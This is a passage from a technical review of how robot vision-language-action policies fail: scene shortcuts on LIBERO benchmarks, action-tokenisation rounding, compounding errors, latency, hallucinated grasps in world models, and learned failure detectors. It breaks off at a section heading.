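Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the background, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task. Models that scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark nearly always failed when the positions or the task changed. With new positions in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% and π0.5 scored 38%. New colours, wording and backgrounds lowered scores less.

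Recordings of individual attempts seem to show why. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When the instruction was a random string of letters, it carried out the usual task.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the scenes, but the sequel, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from an overlapping team, says that such examples don't establish memorisation as the cause. For example, a random string used as an instruction has no correct response, so doing the usual task isn't really a mistake, although it does show that the words had little influence.

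The position test is also harsher than it sounds, because it swaps the target with another object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved three objects in the Goal suite by measured distances and left their old places empty. π0.5 succeeded in 47.5% of attempts when the object had moved less than 20 centimetres, but in 6% when it had moved more than 30. π0 succeeded in 10% and 0%. OpenVLA-OFT, which scores about 97% on LIBERO, failed every time.

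*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table shows percentage success rates for two of them and the average for all ten models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 28.5 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 30.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 50.8 |
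| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.5 |

Changing the camera position or starting pose lowered success rates the most, in some models from about 95% to under 30%. Wrist cameras helped a lot, and three models that had them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts with the main camera blacked out.

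Fei and colleagues found evidence that rewording an instruction has little effect because the model makes little use of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original object.

### Where models stood in late 2026

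Newer models handle these particular changes better. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, about two points more than π0.5, and 96.2% when the robot starts in a new pose. Its model still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is a harder test that adds 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is moving, such as shifting the target mid-reach. It tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks. These are the percentage success rates for some of the policies.

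| Policy | No change | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| Fast-WAM (WAM) | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy (WAM) | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 (VLA) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (VLA) | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

All 17 policies lost at least 16 points under both kinds of change, and their ranking changed too. Fast-WAM scored 4.5 points higher than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks but 11 points lower when something changed before the task started. Neither VLAs nor WAMs were clearly better. Some absolute scores should be treated with caution, since π0 scored 63.8% on the unchanged tasks here but 94.2% in the tests by Fei and colleagues.

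Five policies succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts under either of two changes alone, but in only 9% to 13% under both. These low scores are so similar that the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

### How a shortcut arises

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't the reason the action is right. Suppose a robot learns in two scenes, a kitchen counter and a workbench, each with a cup and a roll of tape. Every demonstration on the counter has the instruction "pick up the cup", and every demonstration on the workbench has the instruction "pick up the tape".

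If a robot's training recordings only ever show it picking up a cup from a counter or tape from a workbench, its policy could learn to find the object named in the instruction. It could also learn to ignore the instruction and reach for the cup whenever it sees the counter and the tape whenever it sees the workbench. Both rules predict every recorded action, so they have the same training loss, and both score 100% on a test that repeats the same pairs of object and location. If the tape is on the counter and someone asks for it, only the first rule succeeds. More recordings of the same two pairs would not help training choose between the rules.

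Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure this problem with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here u is the task and v is something irrelevant to it, such as the scene or the camera position. H is the entropy of each, in bits, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The result is 1 if the scene fully determines the task and the task the scene, and 0 if they are independent. For two equally common scenes, the formula gives:

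| Tasks on the counter | Tasks on the workbench | Ī |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | Tape | 1 |
| Cup, spoon | Tape, screwdriver | 0.67 |
| Cup, sponge | Tape, sponge | 0.4 |
| Cup, tape | Cup, tape | 0 |

In the third row, the task has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the scene has 1 bit. They share 0.5 bits, so Ī = 2 × 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.4. The second and third rows have the same number of tasks per scene, but sharing one task between the scenes weakens the shortcut more than giving each scene a second task of its own.

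Large robot datasets resemble the top rows. Xing and colleagues examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, the pooled dataset that many models train on. Each part had far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and the parts overlapped little with each other. Even DROID, which was designed to be varied, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the image datasets by their measure. Kadam and Parsa note that RT-1's developers had already found that variety in the data mattered more than volume.

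More varied training data can also make generalisation worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulated dataset from two to ten, but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the task.

They then fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. When the camera positions were swapped, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75%. Adding artificial views of the original recordings from the other camera position instead raised it to 55%.

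### Following the scene and ignoring the words

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then tested them with the angles swapped. π0 succeeded in 70% of attempts with the original angles and in none with the swapped ones. In 99% of the swapped tests, it went for the object paired with that camera angle in training. π0.5 did so every time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. All the models were trained on the same data, so how much they rely on camera angle also depends on the model.

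To find where the shortcut arises, the researchers compared the model's internal features h with its average features for the two training pairs:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

c_task is the average for the pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the pair with the same camera angle. If h is 3 units from c_task and 1 from c_cue, and those two are 4 apart, then m = 0.5. A positive value means that the features are closer to those for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, m closely tracked how often the robot took the shortcut.

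They then used attention knockout, which blocks the action tokens from attending to one kind of input at a chosen layer, and measured how m changed. Blocking the image in early layers moved the features away from the shortcut, so the camera angle starts to influence the features in those layers. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction in later layers largely reversed this effect. In the models most prone to shortcuts, it reversed the effect only weakly or moved the features toward the shortcut.

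Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features alone. Training adjusts the image features to make the classifier fail. Because the features keep shifting, the instruction becomes the more dependable cue. π0's success on swapped pairs rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the original pairs.

Scrubbing worked less well for π0.5. It failed in one of three training runs, and average success on the original pairs fell from 66% to 45%. The method also helped with background colour in another simulator and on a real robot, so it isn't limited to camera angles. But each experiment had only two tasks, and the team chose the strength of the extra loss partly based on success on swapped pairs.

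### Following the words and ignoring the scene

In the opposite, less obvious failure, a model responds to the instruction but associates an object's name, such as "butter", with a location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* compares six VLAs in LIBERO's Object suite by recording where the gripper first closes. When Zhang and colleagues kept the scene but asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to where the scene's original target belonged, which is the shortcut described above. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though something else now stood there.

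SmolVLA followed the scene here but not in Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, and π0 did the reverse. The two teams used different training data, so which shortcut a model tends to take is evidently not fixed.

Zhang and colleagues next looked at how strongly the tokens for an object's name attended to each part of the image. In PaliGemma, the VLM that all three π models build on, when a wine bottle was moved, this attention moved with it. The same happened in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. So π0.5 could locate the bottle, but the arm still usually went to the bottle's old position.

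The instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens by two routes. Image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. Action tokens can also attend to the instruction directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 attempts with moved objects:

- With both routes open, the gripper closed on the moved object 29 times.
- With the route through the image blocked, it never did.
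- With the direct route blocked, it did 64 times.

With the direct route blocked and the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the target 199 times out of 200. This is strong evidence about the cause, because the camera images and the instruction stayed the same throughout. The route through the image guides the arm to the object, while the direct route steers it towards the remembered location. Training never penalised this steering, because both routes led to the same place in the demonstrations.

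The team turned this into a correction that needs no retraining. At each flow-matching step, it computes the velocity v three times: normally, with the image route blocked and with the direct route blocked. Subtracting each blocked version from v gives the effect of that route, v_g for the image and v_d for the direct one. The robot then uses

v + 5v_g − v_d

Suppose the target has moved from the left to the right, but the velocity v is −0.4, where negative means left. Blocking the image route gives v_d = −0.5, and blocking the direct route gives v_g = 0.1. The corrected velocity is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the arm moves right.

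The correction raised success with swapped objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%. It can't help if the model doesn't locate the object, as happened with a bottle of barbecue sauce. It also reduced success on LIBERO-Plus's layout changes from 85.8% to 82.5%, and on the original tasks from 96.7% to 95.2%.

### Remedies and the changes they weren't designed for

Fixing one shortcut may leave others in place. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, extra training on data from another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, evidently did not help OpenVLA-OFT handle changes made before the start of an attempt. The version with this training succeeded in 59.2% of those attempts, compared with 59.3% for a similar version without it.

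The same team fine-tuned π0.5 on examples of five kinds of change and tested it on other tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, but most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success on the other four kinds rose by about 9 points on average, and reached only 20.8% with a shifted camera. This was the easier test, because the model had already trained on the same kinds of change and only the tasks were new.

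In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) try to remove several shortcuts at once by changing the training data in three ways. They insert distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path. They write more detailed instructions that specify, for example, which mug to grasp and where. They also add pieces of random or failed movement, labelled with what the robot actually did.

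In a test on a real robot, π0.5 had to put a named object into a named container, in 50 layouts that were not in the training data. Success rose from 42% to 84%, while doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%. In separate tests, the share of attempts in which the robot went for a distracting object fell from 68% to 20%. The share in which it lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing fell from 82% to 24%.

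The robot could have avoided distractors by ignoring its wrist camera, so the team tested for this. When the robot was asked for the distracting object, the new policy chose it in 90% of attempts, about as often as before. A policy with no wrist camera chose it in 48%.

These tests closely match the shortcuts that PerturBot targets. A broader check used RoboTwin's randomised scenes, which have new textures, lighting, clutter, table heights and wording, after training only on tidy scenes. PerturBot succeeded 58.2% of the time, against a published 46.0% for π0.5, though some of that gap may come from differences in the training recipe. Within Liu and colleagues' recipe, leaving out the inserted distractors lowered success to 49.8%, so the distractors account for much of the gain, presumably because the test scenes are cluttered. No test changed the camera position, which had been the hardest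 change to fix in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

Liu and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't depend on completing tasks. GroundFscore combines S, the share of a required change in action that the policy makes when the target or instruction changes, with R, how much its action changes when it shouldn't:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the models avoided shortcut failures. The correlation for ordinary task success was only 0.31, so success rates are a poor guide to whether a policy uses the right evidence.

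**Referential guidance.** Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, leave the policy unchanged and correct its choice of target from outside. Their program, ReGuide, works as follows:

1. A separate module locates the object and destination named in the instruction.
2. ReGuide works out where the policy's next actions would take the gripper.
3. If the gripper is heading for the wrong object, ReGuide moves it close to the right one, in a position typical of the demonstrations.
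4. The policy takes over again and does the grasping or placing.

ReGuide was tested on 16 tasks, each made by changing one element of a LIBERO task, such as the destination or the surrounding scene. π0.5 alone succeeded in 94.0% of attempts on unmodified tasks and 39.0% on the modified ones. ReGuide raised success on the modified tasks to 94.5% when it had exact object positions from the simulator, and to 87.5% when it had to find the objects itself. On a real robot arm, ReGuide raised success with new combinations and unfamiliar objects from 15% to 90%, measured over 100 attempts.

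The policy's own movements still mattered. When the researchers replaced its actions near the object with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper, success in simulation fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. Much of what looks like a missing skill therefore comes from choosing the wrong target. But ReGuide doesn't improve the policy's understanding of the instruction, because another program now interprets it. All the tests also changed the object, destination or scene, which is what ReGuide was built to handle. A new camera angle could still disrupt the grasp.

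### Is narrow fine-tuning to blame?

Defenders of these models can reply that LIBERO causes the problem by rewarding memorisation, because developers fine-tune a broadly pretrained model on 50 demonstrations of each task in nearly fixed scenes. A model trained on hundreds of homes might not memorise scenes this way. Good evidence supports part of this argument. π0.5 did housework in homes it had not trained in, and one extra object undid most of π0's reliance on the camera position.

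But small fine-tuning sets can't be the whole explanation. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0 and π0.5 were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, yet π0.5 performed far better when objects were moved. Even before that fine-tuning, π0 lacked the attention from object names to moved objects, which fits the concern that robot training can damage the backbone's knowledge. Xing and colleagues also tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment without further fine-tuning. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a can of Coke, which was a task from a different part of the dataset.

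Blind comparisons on real robots, such as RoboArena, avoid LIBERO's main flaw. RoboArena's evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, so developers can't train on the test. π0.5's good results there would be hard to explain if it could only replay memorised scenes. But RoboArena ranks policies against each other, and a policy can rank well while failing most of its attempts. The evaluators also change the room, the objects and the wording together, so it's hard to tell which change caused a failure.

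## Errors that arise in tokenising and in acting over time

A policy that relies on the right cues can still miss a socket with a plug because its camera images contain too little detail, its output describes the movement too coarsely, or a good plan comes too late. Only models that write actions as discrete tokens make errors by rounding movements to fixed codes or produce outputs that cannot be decoded. Loss of visual detail affects any model that compresses its images, while drift and delay affect almost any learned controller. Any model that predicts outcomes can wrongly predict success, and a poor video tokeniser can make these errors worse.

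### Detail lost on input

Whether a model can make out an object depends partly on how many tokens the object covers. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure this as

S = m · s / t

where m is the object's size in pixels, s the factor by which the image is resized, and t the width of one token in pixels. Suppose an image 224 pixels wide covers a metre of table and each token covers 14 pixels. A token is then 6.25 centimetres wide, and a 2-centimetre bolt has S = 0.32. If a wrist camera's image covers only 15 centimetres, the same bolt has S = 2.1.

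On test images, the S at which a VLM found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 lets users change the number of tokens without changing the pixels, which makes it possible to separate the tokeniser's losses from the camera's. In one test, raising the number of tokens from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of 8-pixel objects the model found from 44% to 71%, so the lowest setting had lost objects that were present in the image. These tests involved finding many small symbols and are only a rough guide to robot tasks.

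Coarse tokens can also merge neighbouring objects. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) found that a 4 by 4 grid of tokens put two objects in the same cell in 73% of 59 simulated maze tasks, an 8 by 8 grid in 54%, and a 16 by 16 grid in none. In *RoboTeam* (2026), language models controlled robot arms using images of only 128 by 80 pixels. They noted that adjacent cubes of the same colour could merge and that they couldn't judge depth finely enough to seat a blade. Enlarging the images in software added no information.

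Small changes in depth are hard to detect because they barely change the camera image. If a 10-centimetre box a metre from the camera is 22 pixels wide, moving it 5 millimetres closer widens it by about a tenth of a pixel. A 30 Hz camera can also miss fast contact, since a click lasting 20 milliseconds can fit between two frames. *TransDex* (2026) reports that transparent objects refract and reflect light in ways that make them hard to perceive, especially for policies that use 3D data.

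More tokens don't reliably improve control, however. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) reports that increasing an encoder's tokens per camera view from 196 to 400 raised success by 1.2 and 4.2 points in two tests. Qian, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Where to Look and at What Precision*, cite a test in which larger images tripled OpenVLA's training time without improving control. Compression can even improve performance. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a small policy scored 97.0% on LIBERO with 48 tokens per view and 83.2% with all 256. In *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), π0 scored 95.5% when trained to pick out four visual tokens and 94.4% with the full set.

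LIBERO is an easy test for compression because its scenes are nearly fixed. Performance also depends on which information the compression keeps. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a compressor to keep the parts of an image that affect the robot's actions. With about 64% of the compressed values kept, the robot succeeded in 61.3% of simulated attempts. It succeeded in 0.8% when the same share was chosen at random, and in 8.8% when it was chosen by a standard measure of visual importance. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the learned selection, because the system had trained only with that selection.

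Many failures have little to do with finding the object. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) presents a method that highlights the target in the camera images. In 49% of the failures on a real robot, the highlight was correct in every relevant view, and the robot failed for other reasons, such as colliding with clutter or placing the object inaccurately.

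### Rounding errors and faulty tokens

If tokens encode the change in position at each step, small rounding errors can add up. In an example from *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a gripper moves 3.4 millimetres three times, but the tokeniser can only encode multiples of 10 millimetres. If it rounds each movement separately, it encodes zero every time and the decoded gripper never moves. ActionCodec2 instead tracks the decoded position and encodes the distance from there to the next true position.

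| Step | True position | Decoded, each step rounded separately | Decoded by ActionCodec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| 2 | 6.8 mm | 0 mm | 10 mm |
| 3 | 10.2 mm | 0 mm | 10 mm |

ActionCodec2's error never exceeds 5 millimetres here, because each step corrects what the previous ones left over. To guarantee a maximum error of ε on one axis, it needs

N = ⌈1 + Δ / (2ε)⌉

different movements, where Δ is the range of possible movements in one step and the brackets mean rounding up. An arm that can move 80 millimetres in either direction per step has Δ = 160, so 17 movements are enough for a 5-millimetre guarantee. Binning absolute positions across a 4-metre workspace would take 400 bins.

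Dong and colleagues encoded LIBERO demonstrations, decoded them and replayed the result without camera feedback. FAST reproduced each action to within 1 millimetre, but its errors added up to about 40 millimetres per episode, and 90% of its replays succeeded. ActionCodec2 stayed within 5 millimetres, and 97% of its replays succeeded. A policy with cameras can correct some of this drift, and one trained with FAST tokens scored 92.8% on LIBERO, compared with 90% for the FAST replays. An error of 5 millimetres is still too large for inserting a small plug, and the team also offers a version with a 1-millimetre tolerance.

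A wrong token can cause a larger error than rounding. In FAST, each number describes a wave that spans the whole chunk. In the earlier example of a steady rise, the integers 10, −4, 0 and 0 decode to 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76. If the model writes −8 instead of −4, they decode to −0.02, 0.28, 0.72 and 1.02, so one mistake changes all four positions and makes the movement twice as steep. FAST policies can also produce outputs that can't be decoded. ActionCodec2 avoids this problem because the model can always complete an unfinished step.

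Tokenisers can also learn to tolerate mistakes, as the tests that scrambled ActionCodec's tokens suggested. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) trained tokenisers on deliberately altered tokens and added a term to balance how often each token appears. With one small tokeniser, this raised success on the Robomimic benchmark from 73.4% to 86.1% but lowered it on RoboTwin from 73.3% to 62.7%. With a larger version, success on RoboTwin rose from 32.0% to 58.7%, so the benefit evidently depends on the tokeniser and the task.

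### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the situations that demonstrators reached. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the policy faces a view with fewer examples in its training data, so its next action is less reliable and may move the gripper further off course. Using continuous actions instead of discrete tokens doesn't prevent this. Causal confusion can make it worse, since a policy that copies its own recent motion will also copy its mistakes.

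A standard bound describes the worst case. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is still in familiar situations. Suppose also that after the first mistake every remaining step goes wrong. A first mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on, so

expected wrong steps ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

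This bound grows with the square of the task's length. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it is 50.5 wrong steps. If the robot recovered from every mistake within k steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be at most kεT, which grows in proportion to the task's length and is one wrong step for the same ε and T when k = 1.

The chance of finishing without an unrecovered error also falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. If it recovers from nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making 90% fewer mistakes.

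Grouping actions into chunks reduces the number of decisions a robot makes. With 25 actions per chunk, 100 actions take four decisions, and a 1% chance of error per decision gives a 96% chance of success. In practice, a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single action, and the robot can't correct it midway. If the chance of error per chunk is 5%, the chance of success falls to 81%.

Human corrections address the cause more directly. A person takes over when the robot goes wrong, which adds recoveries to the training data from situations that the policy's own errors lead to. These corrections improved garment folding for both Meituan's model and π0.5.

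Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 also learns from its own attempts, using a method called RECAP. As Kadam and Parsa describe it, the training data combine demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going, and each action's "advantage" measures how much better it turned out than expected. The policy receives this advantage as an input during training, so it can learn from poor actions without treating them as good examples. The company applied the method to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In the 100-step example, halving the failures would raise success from 37% to 68%.

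### Acting on an old image

The world keeps changing while a model computes a chunk of actions. If computation and communication take 120 milliseconds, an object on a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 2.4 centimetres before the robot starts to respond. If the robot then acts for half a second without a new image, the object will have moved about 12 centimetres in total.

The simplest robots stop and wait for each new chunk of actions. Computing the next chunk while the robot moves removes the pause but can cause a jerk. If the old and new chunks would take the robot around opposite sides of an obstacle, switching between them midway requires a sudden change of direction, and averaging them can cause a collision.

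Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with real-time chunking, which needs no retraining:

1. The robot starts computing a new chunk while it carries out the current one.
2. The program estimates the delay d, in time steps, from the longest of several recent delays.
3. It fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to match the old one, because the robot will have carried them out by the time the new chunk is ready.
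4. Flow matching fills in the rest, with an added term that pulls the overlapping actions towards the old chunk.

The pull weakens for later actions, so the robot can still respond to the new image. In a chunk of 16 actions with a delay of four steps, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weights then fall from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven actions, and the last five have a weight of 0.

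Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They ran 480 trials, some with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. The robot worked at the same pace at every delay with real-time chunking, but became steadily slower when it stopped to wait. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much with the added delay that a safety stop shut them down. The robot also made fewer mistakes with real-time chunking, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time.

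The method doesn't remove the delay, since the robot can't react to anything new during the fixed actions. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) points out that the delay is also hard to estimate, because it varies with network traffic and processor load. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026), which applies the idea to models that generate action tokens in sequence, notes that an uninterrupted stream of actions doesn't guarantee success.

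Discrete tokens add their own delay, because tokenisers such as FAST can't decode the first action until the model has generated the whole chunk. ActionCodec2, released in November 2026, gives each time step its own tokens and merges those that often occur together, including tokens from neighbouring steps. The robot can act as soon as the model has generated one complete step. In real-robot tests, the first action was ready after about 50 milliseconds, compared with 607 for FAST. Task progress averaged 74% with ActionCodec2 and 51% with FAST, over 50 attempts each.

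Dong and colleagues also ran LIBERO without its usual pauses. The simulator ran continuously at 20 Hz, and the robot stood still whenever it had no action ready.

| Tokeniser | Simulator pauses | Simulator keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| FAST | 92.8% | 35.9% |
| ActionCodec | 95.1% | 84.5% |
| ActionCodec2, whole chunks | – | 73.1% |
| ActionCodec2, streaming | 96.7% | 91.0% |

The last two rows use the same trained model, so the 18-point difference between them comes from releasing actions early. Without streaming, ActionCodec2 did worse than the original ActionCodec.

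Streaming also lets the model use new information partway through a chunk. Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions with and without this feedback. When the simulator varied weights and friction, feedback raised success from 64.7% to 79.0%. When the objects were moving, it raised the share of successful grasps from 27.6% to 46.2%. But the feedback was exact measurements of the robot or the objects, taken from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate the objects' positions from images, which takes time and adds errors.

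### Grasps that succeed only in the predicted video

A video model may show a gripper lifting an object that the real gripper would have missed. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the real robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean, convincing lift, even though its instruction described a failed lift.

This probably happens because training videos mostly show successes. If a closing gripper is nearly always followed by a lift, a model can predict the lift from the arm's movement alone, whether or not the fingers hold anything. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that one of its video models inferred grasps this way. The tokeniser may also contribute. *EmbodiedVAE* (2026) reports that a model built on a general-purpose video autoencoder produced attractive images that didn't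 follow the robot's actions accurately.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether Cosmos Policy could predict when a robot's actions would fail. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran each altered version to check whether it really failed. They then used the model to predict a score for each version, counting anything above 0.5 as a predicted success. In LIBERO's Goal suite, the model predicted success for about 80% of 484 failing sequences. Its average score was 0.602 for failures and 0.605 for successes, so the scores barely distinguished the two.

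The same problem appeared with a real arm picking up a cup. In 27 of 30 failing cases, a video model's prediction was closer to the image of a successful attempt than to the image of the real failure. This measure may overstate the problem. Human judges rated a similar model's videos for 15 of the 30 cases and saw success in 8, compared with 13 by the automatic measure.

Training on verified failures, along with altered movements that still succeeded, reduced the false successes to between 30% and 43% in LIBERO and to 10 of 30 on the real arm. But control did not improve. Average success across LIBERO was 96.6%, compared with 96.8% for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. In another simulator, one version of the repair reduced success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 attempts to 17.

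Other evidence, including DreamZero's failures, suggests that inaccurate predictions do limit control. In *WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on the action module alone raised success on LIBERO's Object suite from 68% to 78%, and improving the video model as well raised it to 82%. On a longer plant-watering task, success was 19% before this training, 18% after training only the action module, and 22% after training both. These differences are small, and the paper reports no margins of error for them.

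False successes also distort tests that run a policy inside a video model instead of on a robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared such tests with a conventional simulator, using four policies. The relationship for an ordinary video model was roughly

estimated success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

This formula gives a score of 8.7% to a policy that never succeeds and 91.4% to one that succeeds 90% of the time. Weak policies gain most, so the gap between good and bad policies looks smaller. Training on altered actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

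Some faults in generated video are easy to spot. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes objects that fall apart or change shape once the robot touches them, and its automatic judge can recognise many of these cases. But judges make mistakes even on accurate videos. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested one on 500 recordings from a conventional simulator. The judge labelled 24 of 224 failures as successes and 8 of 276 successes as failures, so the estimated success rate was 58.4% instead of the true 55.2%. Such a judge would add its own bias to the video model's.

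## Can failures be detected before they cause harm?

A robot that misses a grasp may carry on as if it had succeeded. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, shows OpenVLA missing an object and then making the movements to put it down anyway. A person watching would notice at once, but the policy has no built-in check on whether its last step worked.

Smooth movement is poor evidence that a robot is doing the right thing. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to move as smoothly as its demonstrators did, and flow matching produces a plausible movement whether or not the scene is familiar.

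Policies that write discrete tokens output a probability for each one, but a low probability is an unreliable warning of failure because it measures how well a movement fits the training data, not what the movement will do. In the earlier example, where half the demonstrators pass the bottle on one side and half on the other, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit, although both paths are safe. A policy that has learned a shortcut might give 99% probability to reaching for the cup's old position, in which case the entropy is only 0.08 bits even though the robot misses. The probabilities also don't measure the consequences of an error, since a one-centimetre error is harmless over a bare table but not next to a full glass.

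### Detectors that use the policy's own features

*SAFE* uses the features in the policy's last layer, before the policy turns them into actions.

1. Researchers run the policy on several tasks, store its features at every decision, and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. They train a small network to compute a failure score from the features so far.
3. They set a threshold for each moment, using successful attempts, so that at most a chosen share of successes would ever cross it.
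4. On the robot, the detector raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold.

Step 3 uses conformal prediction, which guarantees the false-alarm rate only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. Attempts at a new task may not resemble them.

The table compares methods on simulated tasks not used to train the detectors. Each number is the probability, in percent, that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing gives 50.

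| Method | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| STAC: disagreement between successive chunks | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| Distance from features of past successes and failures | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |

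SAFE detected failures best on average, but no method was best in every case. Token probabilities detected OpenVLA's failures about as well as guessing, and π0 has no token probabilities because it generates continuous actions.

Checking whether sampled actions disagree works fairly well but takes time. Generating ten samples instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond. STAC's original design uses 256 samples, so a test with ten may understate its performance. Disagreement checks can also raise a false alarm when samples split between two good paths, or miss a failure when a shortcut sends every sample to the same wrong place. Real-time chunking could weaken these checks further, because it is designed to make successive chunks match.

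*VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares chunks that the policy has already generated, so it needs no extra samples. It combines this comparison with a measure of how unusual the policy's features are, and it doesn't require examples of failure.

*SAFE* also reports tests on a real Franka arm, using 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. The simpler version of SAFE again did best. But in the failures the paper illustrates, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

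### Does the alarm come in time?

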